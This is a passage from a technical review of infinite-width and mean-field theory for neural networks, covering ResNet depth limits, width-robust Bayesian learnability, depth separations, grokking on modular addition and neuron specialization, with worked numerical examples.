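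The theorem takes the width to infinity before the depth and covers a fixed number of training steps, each using one example. It also assumes that the limiting equations have a solution. The mean squared error due to finite depth L is of order 1/L, so the typical error is of order 1/√L.

### Flowing instead of folding

Depth can merge distinct points in the sawtooth network but not in the Neural Mean ODE. Each layer of the sawtooth network folds the interval in two, so that 1/4 and 3/4 land on the same point. In the Neural Mean ODE, two hidden states that start apart never meet, so only the final readout can assign them the same output.

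Steepness is limited too. If the right-hand side of the equation changes by at most K times as much as the hidden state does, the distance between two states can grow by a factor of at most e^K across the network, however many layers it has. Reproducing the slope of 1,024 in the sawtooth with ten folds requires a K of at least 6.9 if the input and output maps add no steepness, and each additional fold raises this minimum by 0.69. A larger K requires larger weights, whereas additional layers only bring the network closer to the same limit. Removing one layer out of 100 changes the result by about 1%, while removing one fold from the sawtooth halves the number of teeth.

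The distribution of units changes with depth, and units near the output use what earlier units have computed, so the layers are more than extra samples. This composition happens across many layers rather than from one layer to the next.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, looked for such behavior in language models. In Pythia-410m, the middle layers turn the hidden state by small and similar angles for 99.6% of tokens, and in deeper models of the same family the angles shrink roughly in proportion to 1/L. From about 200 published training results for the Chinchilla models, they estimate that the depth-dependent part of the loss falls as L^(−1.2 ± 0.3). These results are evidence against each layer doing something drastic.

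However, the updates of neighboring layers were only weakly correlated. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against a smooth process and conclude that the layers mostly average out one another's errors. The two descriptions may be more compatible than this suggests. At Chizat's critical scale, the random part of a layer's step has size √(D/M)/L. With M = 4D this is 0.5/L, about as large as the average step, so neighboring steps can point in quite different directions even though their running total follows a smooth curve.

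### Which practical networks the bound covers

The bounds so far compare a network with a limit that still depends on D. In March 2026, Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, let D grow as well, which adds an error of order 1/√D. The total is then

$$\frac1L+\sqrt{\frac{D}{LM}}+\frac1{\sqrt D}$$

They still require M to be at least proportional to D. Practical models meet this condition in their ordinary two-layer blocks: in the Llama 3 language models, M is three to four times D. For the two models of Dey and colleagues, where M = 4D, the three terms are:

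| Model | 1/L | √(D/(LM)) | 1/√D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, D = 1,984 | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.022 |
| 179 layers, D = 832 | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.035 |

All are small, but each comes with an unknown constant that may grow faster than exponentially with the number of training steps. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a full training run.

Chaintron and colleagues also ask which shape brings a network of a given size closest to the limit. Using a conjectured, slightly sharper estimate of the output error, they find that D and M should grow like the square of L. With 32 times as many parameters, the depth would double and both widths would quadruple. Dey and colleagues similarly found that the best ratio of width to depth rises with model size, although they measured loss rather than distance to a limit.

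A second paper, *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, November 2026), removes the condition on M, the number of units per layer. It proves that LM, the total number of units across the L layers, only has to be much larger than the embedding dimension D, apart from logarithmic factors. One unit per layer is therefore enough if L is much larger than D. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the complete argument for this step in response to a single prompt. The constants no longer depend on the number of training examples, but they can still grow exponentially or faster with the number of training steps.

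The November paper also simplifies the limit. When the input and output have fixed dimensions, the hidden state of the infinitely large network stays in a space whose dimension is at most the sum of the two. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input values and ten classes, this bound is 3,082. Training is then ordinary gradient descent on a Neural Mean ODE with Gaussian starting weights, without the need to track correlations between all earlier training steps. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 219 network shapes, each trained for only ten steps, the error in the hidden state scaled with the number of parameters P as P^(−0.133), close to the predicted P^(−0.122).

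The theory is less informative about the attention blocks in transformers, which combine information from different words. The units of these blocks are attention heads, so M is the number of heads. The 32-layer model of Dey and colleagues has 31 heads per layer, so D/(LM) is about 2 for its attention blocks, compared with 0.008 for its other blocks. Chizat treats the size of a head, 64 in this model, as a constant, so the bound cannot be used to determine how closely such a block follows the limit.

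Mixture-of-experts models, in which a router decides how much each of many subnetworks (experts) contributes, may still need wide layers. An informal analysis in the November paper suggests that each expert must be wide. The router learns from each expert's output separately, so random errors in that output affect the router's training before they can average out over the layers.

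## What infinitely wide networks can learn from limited data

With enough neurons, a two-layer network can represent any function of d bits, including functions that no network of feasible size can compute. An infinitely wide network might therefore succeed because it has more neurons than any real network, and the mean-field limit would then be a poor guide to ordinary networks. The VC dimension does not help determine whether this happens, because it is infinite at infinite width.

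Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) prove in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* that infinite width gives no such advantage if the depth is fixed. With mean-field scaling, an infinitely wide network can learn a function of d bits from polynomially many examples exactly when some network with polynomial width and weights computes that function accurately. A learner of polynomial width then succeeds too.

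The scaling affects how much data an infinitely wide network needs. In the lazy regime, the network is a kernel method and needs far more examples to learn products of many bits. In a toy model from the forum post *infinite width mlps as an ensemble prior*, such networks need exponentially more data than Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that favors functions with short programs. The post suggests that a different initialization or regularization would probably fix this.

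### The cost of a function per neuron

Vaintrob and Hänni study a Bayesian learner. It starts from a prior π₀, under which all weights are independent Gaussians, and gives more probability to weights that fit the examples:

$$\pi(\theta)\;\propto\;\pi_0(\theta)\,e^{-N\beta\,\mathcal{L}(\theta)}$$

Here 𝓛 is the mean squared error on the examples, and β sets how strongly the examples count. The learner then draws a network at random from this distribution, called the posterior. Noisy gradient descent with weight decay samples from such a distribution if it runs long enough.

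How hard a function y is to learn depends on how likely the prior is to produce it. Vaintrob and Hänni measure this by the reduced entropy,

$$s(y,\varepsilon)=\limsup_{N\to\infty}\,-\frac1N\log\pi_0\big(\text{mean squared error on }y\text{ is at most }\varepsilon\big)$$

For example, if a good fit requires every neuron to fall in a region of probability e⁻³, a network of width N fits with probability e^(−3N), and the reduced entropy s is 3. The zero function has s = 0, because the output of a wide random network is already close to zero. A network with about 2^d neurons can memorize any function on all 2^d inputs, so s is at most polynomial in 2^d. The functions of interest are those for which s is polynomial in d.

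The prior probability of a good fit shrinks like e^(−Ns), which is why the exponent in the posterior also contains N. Without that N, a fixed number of examples would not influence an infinitely wide network.

### Cloning a small network

If a small network computes the target, the reduced entropy is small, because one can copy the small network into a wide one. Take a network with two neurons in each hidden layer and these weights between two of the layers:

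$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the lower layer's neurons output 0.6 and 0.2. The weighted sums are 1.0 and 1.2. Dividing by √2, the square root of the width, gives 0.71 and 0.85. Now replace each neuron with two clones and use the weights

$$W'=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}2&2&-1&-1\\2&2&-1&-1\\1&1&3&3\\1&1&3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The lower layer now outputs 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first row of the matrix in brackets gives a sum of 2.0, and dividing by √2 and by √4 gives 0.71 again. The third row gives 0.85. Each clone therefore has the same value as the original neuron, so the average at the output does not change. With m clones of each neuron, the factor in front of the matrix is 1/√m.

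The Gaussian prior penalizes weights by half the sum of their squares. For the first neuron, this sum is 2² + 1² = 5 before cloning. After cloning, the average over the two copies is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/2 = 5, so the penalty per neuron is the same at every width.

An exact copy has probability zero, so the proof allows a small tolerance ρ. If the small network has W neurons per layer, at most d + W + 1 numbers per neuron have to be close to their targets: the d first-layer weights, one combined weight for each group of clones, and the output weight. All other directions can stay random, because clones in the same group have nearly equal outputs and the random parts cancel. With 10 inputs and W = 2, this is 13 numbers. At ρ = 0.01, each contributes about log 100 = 4.6 plus an amount that depends on its target, so the total is at least 60 per neuron, regardless of the wide network's width. The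 proof requires a much smaller tolerance, but the total depends on the tolerance only through its logarithm and stays polynomial.

### Shrinking a wide network

For the other direction, one starts with an infinitely wide network with low reduced entropy and looks for a small one that computes nearly the same function. If the neurons were independent draws from a fixed distribution, sampling N₀ of them would be expected to give an error of order 1/√N₀. In a deeper network, however, the distribution depends on the data, and the data might have changed each neuron slightly in an enormous number of directions.

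Vaintrob and Hänni treat a neuron as a list of its values on all 2^d inputs. They split this list into directions, ranked by how strongly the outputs of the layer below vary along them. Since these outputs are at most 1 in size, the mean squares along all directions add up to at most 1, so at most 100 directions can have a mean square of 0.01 or more. They call directions above such a cutoff λ active and the rest lazy.

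The construction samples polynomially many neurons, keeps their active parts and redraws their lazy parts from the prior. Deleting the lazy parts would not work, because their combined noise affects a neuron's typical output. For example, a million directions with a mean square of one millionth each have a total mean square of 1. Redrawing works because the particular values of the noise hardly matter. For a bounded, smooth function of a neuron's value at one input, redrawing changes the average by at most √λ·c, where c measures how strongly the data affect the lazy directions. Low reduced entropy keeps c polynomial.

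The resulting network has polynomial width and differs from the infinitely wide one by at most a chosen δ on every input. The probability of a large error on any one input falls exponentially with width, so bounding the error on all 2^d inputs requires only about d times the width.

### From fitting to learning

Suppose a small network computes the target. The learning guarantee then takes three steps:

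1. Cloning shows that the prior gives enough probability to networks that fit the examples. The posterior can therefore fit them at a polynomial cost per neuron.
2. Shrinking shows that a network drawn from the posterior computes nearly the same function as some network of polynomial width.
3. Networks of that size have polynomially many parameters. With enough examples, still polynomially many, their error on the examples is close to their error on new inputs, and the same then holds for the infinitely wide network.

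For the converse, suppose the infinitely wide network learns the target from n examples. A network with about n neurons can memorize those examples, and cloning its neurons gives a wide network that also fits them, with an entropy per neuron polynomial in n and d. The posterior is therefore at most this far from the prior. Since the posterior also does well on new inputs, functions close to the target have low reduced entropy, and shrinking then gives a small network that computes the target.

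Reduced entropy and the smallest sufficient width are thus the same measure of difficulty, up to polynomial factors. An infinitely wide network has no finite neuron count, but its prior still penalizes a function about as much as a penalty on neuron count would.

### Data, time and depth

The theorem bounds the number of examples needed, not the computing time. Consider the product of 50 unknown bits out of 100. It depends only on how many of the 50 bits are −1, so about 50 steep neurons can compute it. The theorem therefore implies that, as d grows, the Bayesian learner can learn such products from polynomially many examples. By the counting argument from the staircase section, a kernel method would need about 5 × 10²⁸ examples for the 100-bit case. But drawing a network from the posterior may take extremely long. Gradient descent also has difficulty learning such products, as it did with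 x₁x₂x₃. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical training finds the posterior.

The bounds also get worse quickly with depth. Each layer multiplies the error from the layer below by a polynomial factor, so the degree of the final polynomial grows with the number of layers. If each layer contributed a factor of d² to the required width, a network with 100 inputs would need 10¹² neurons per layer at depth 3 and 10⁴⁰ at depth 10. The theorem also doesn't cover widths that are finite but larger than any polynomial.

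### Depth still matters when width is free

The equivalence relates networks of different widths but the same depth, so depth separations between small networks also hold at infinite width. If small depth-3 networks compute a function of bits that no small depth-2 network with moderate weights approximates well, then an infinitely wide depth-3 network learns the function from polynomially many examples, but an infinitely wide depth-2 network does not.

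In *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024), Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues had already proved such a separation for a different learner, which can use any width but trades off error on the examples against the sum of the squared weights. The input is a pair of random unit vectors with d entries each. The target multiplies their inner product by √d and applies a sawtooth function with 3d teeth between −1 and 1.

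With depth 3, the learner needs on the order of d¹⁵/ε² examples to reach an error of ε. With depth 2, its average error stays above 0.0001 unless the number of examples is exponential in d, even if someone who knows the target chooses the best trade-off. The argument for depth 2 goes as follows:

1. A depth-2 network with small weights can be replaced by a narrow one, by sampling its neurons. No narrow depth-2 network approximates this target, so any good approximation must have exponentially large weights.
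2. A depth-2 network can fit n examples exactly with a sum of squares of order n^((d+3)/(d−1)), which for large d is only slightly more than n.
3. The learner prefers this cheap fit to the true function until n itself is exponential.

A depth-3 network avoids the problem because one hidden layer can approximate the inner product and the next can compute the sawtooth. The sum of squares is then only of order d^(5/2).

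Parkinson and colleagues also prove that depth-3 networks can learn from polynomially many examples anything that depth-2 networks can, though the number guaranteed to suffice is larger for depth 3. Extra depth can therefore reduce the amount of data needed from exponential to polynomial, even when width is unlimited. However, d¹⁵ is 10³⁰ at d = 100, although Parkinson and colleagues expect that this figure can be lowered. The target also oscillates faster as d grows, and the theorem assumes that the learner finds the best trade-off but doesn't show that training does.

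### Predicting the weights for modular addition

Bayesian theory can sometimes predict both whether a network learns and what its neurons compute. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, calculated the distribution of learned weights for addition modulo a prime P. The network receives two numbers and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by P, a standard task for studying grokking, which is a sudden rise in accuracy on new examples after a long period of poor performance.

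Each neuron has one weight for every possible value of each number and squares its total input. The task looks the same if one shifts all the numbers by a constant, so the weights split into waves of different frequencies that one can treat separately. Let Φ be the squared strength of one frequency in a neuron's weights. Its probability is proportional to e^(−P·S(Φ)), up to a constant in the exponent, with

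$$S(\Phi)=\Phi-u\,a^2\,\Phi^2+\frac{\gamma}{3}\,\Phi^3$$

The first term comes from the prior and favors small weights. The second favors weights that help with the task. Its strength u increases as the training noise decreases, and a is the share of the target that the network has not yet learned. The last term is an extra weight penalty, chosen to keep the calculation simple.

At high noise, S is lowest at Φ = 0, and the neurons learn nothing useful. For P = 401, a second minimum becomes equally deep when the noise variance falls to about 0.227. Some weights move there and learn part of the target. This lowers a, which makes the second minimum less favorable for the remaining weights. The two groups therefore coexist, like water droplets in vapor, until the noise variance falls to about 0.175, where a has dropped from 1 to 0.7. Below that noise level, the minimum at zero no longer matters.

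At the second minimum, a neuron's weights follow cosine waves, as Andrey Gromov had found in earlier experiments on modular addition. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel solved their equations for this task numerically and compared the form of the weights with Gromov's results. Vaintrob and Greenspan therefore overstate the evidence when they describe the explanation as experimentally verified to extremely high precision. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel also assumed that the network is trained on all P² possible sums, so their calculation cannot predict how many sums are enough.

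Their closer test used another target, z − 0.3(z³ − 3z), where z is the input along one hidden direction. They trained 200 networks, starting from a base size of 700 neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. As they scaled up this setup, the distribution of weights along the hidden direction matched the prediction more closely. The networks began to learn the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas a kernel method would need about 500,000.

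### When a few neurons do all the work

A density describes a network well only if no single neuron matters much. Whether this is true depends partly on the activation function. Suppose 10,000 neurons have to produce an output of order one under mean-field scaling. If they all contribute equally, each with input and output weights of about 1, the total penalty (half the sum of the squared weights) is 10,000. If one neuron produces the whole output, it must contribute 10,000 before the division by N. A ReLU neuron can do this with input and output weights of about 100, for the same penalty of 10,000. A neuron whose activation is at most 1 needs an output weight of at least 10,000, which raises the penalty to at least 50 million. Therefore, only the ReLU network can concentrate its output in one neuron without a much larger penalty.

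*Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (van Meegen and Sompolinsky, 2024) reports this difference in networks sampled from the posterior. Large groups of neurons represented each part of the task in sigmoid networks, but only a few neurons did in ReLU networks. The correlations between the hidden layer's responses to different examples looked similar in both cases, so theories based only on these correlations miss the difference. Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem assumes a bounded activation function, so it does not cover ReLU networks.

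With a factor of 1/√N instead of 1/N, even bounded neurons specialize. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) estimates how many do so when the target is a cubic polynomial of the input along one hidden direction. Suppose M of the N neurons align with that direction.

1. A random neuron's weight along any one direction is about 1/√d. A weight of order one is therefore √d standard deviations from zero and costs about d, so M aligned neurons cost about Md.
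2. Each output weight, including the factor, has a typical size of 1/√N. For M of them to add up to order one, each has to be about 1/M, which costs about N/M in total.
3. The sum Md + N/M is smallest at M = √(N/d), where it is about √(Nd).

For a fixed noise level, the number of examples must be at least proportional to the negative log of the prior probability. This quantity resembles the reduced entropy but is not divided by N. In experiments with trained networks, the number of specialized neurons did grow in proportion to √(N/d).

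Repeating the estimate with mean-field scaling changes the second cost to N²/M, and M becomes N/√d. For d = 100, this gives:

| Width N | Aligned neurons, factor 1/√N | Share | Aligned neurons, factor 1/N | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 100,000 | 10% |

With the factor 1/√N, the aligned neurons become a smaller share of the network as it widens, so the limiting density does not capture them, although the network relies on them at any practical width. Learning with random features has a cost of about d³, so specialization has the lower cost as long as N is below d⁵, or ten billion neurons at d = 100. Beyond that width, the network behaves like a kernel method. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Mingard and colleagues, 2025) likewise derives a theory that reduces to kernel regression at infinite width but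 predicts an abrupt alignment with the target at finite width. With the factor 1/N, the share of aligned neurons stays fixed, and the cost is about √d per neuron at every width.

In networks with two hidden layers, the widths also influence which layer specializes. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel predict that a narrow first hidden layer aligns some of its neurons with the hidden direction. Once its width exceeds about √(N₂d), where N₂ is the second layer's width, it becomes more favorable for neurons in the second layer to align and for the first layer to stay random. They saw this switch in trained networks as they widened the first layer.
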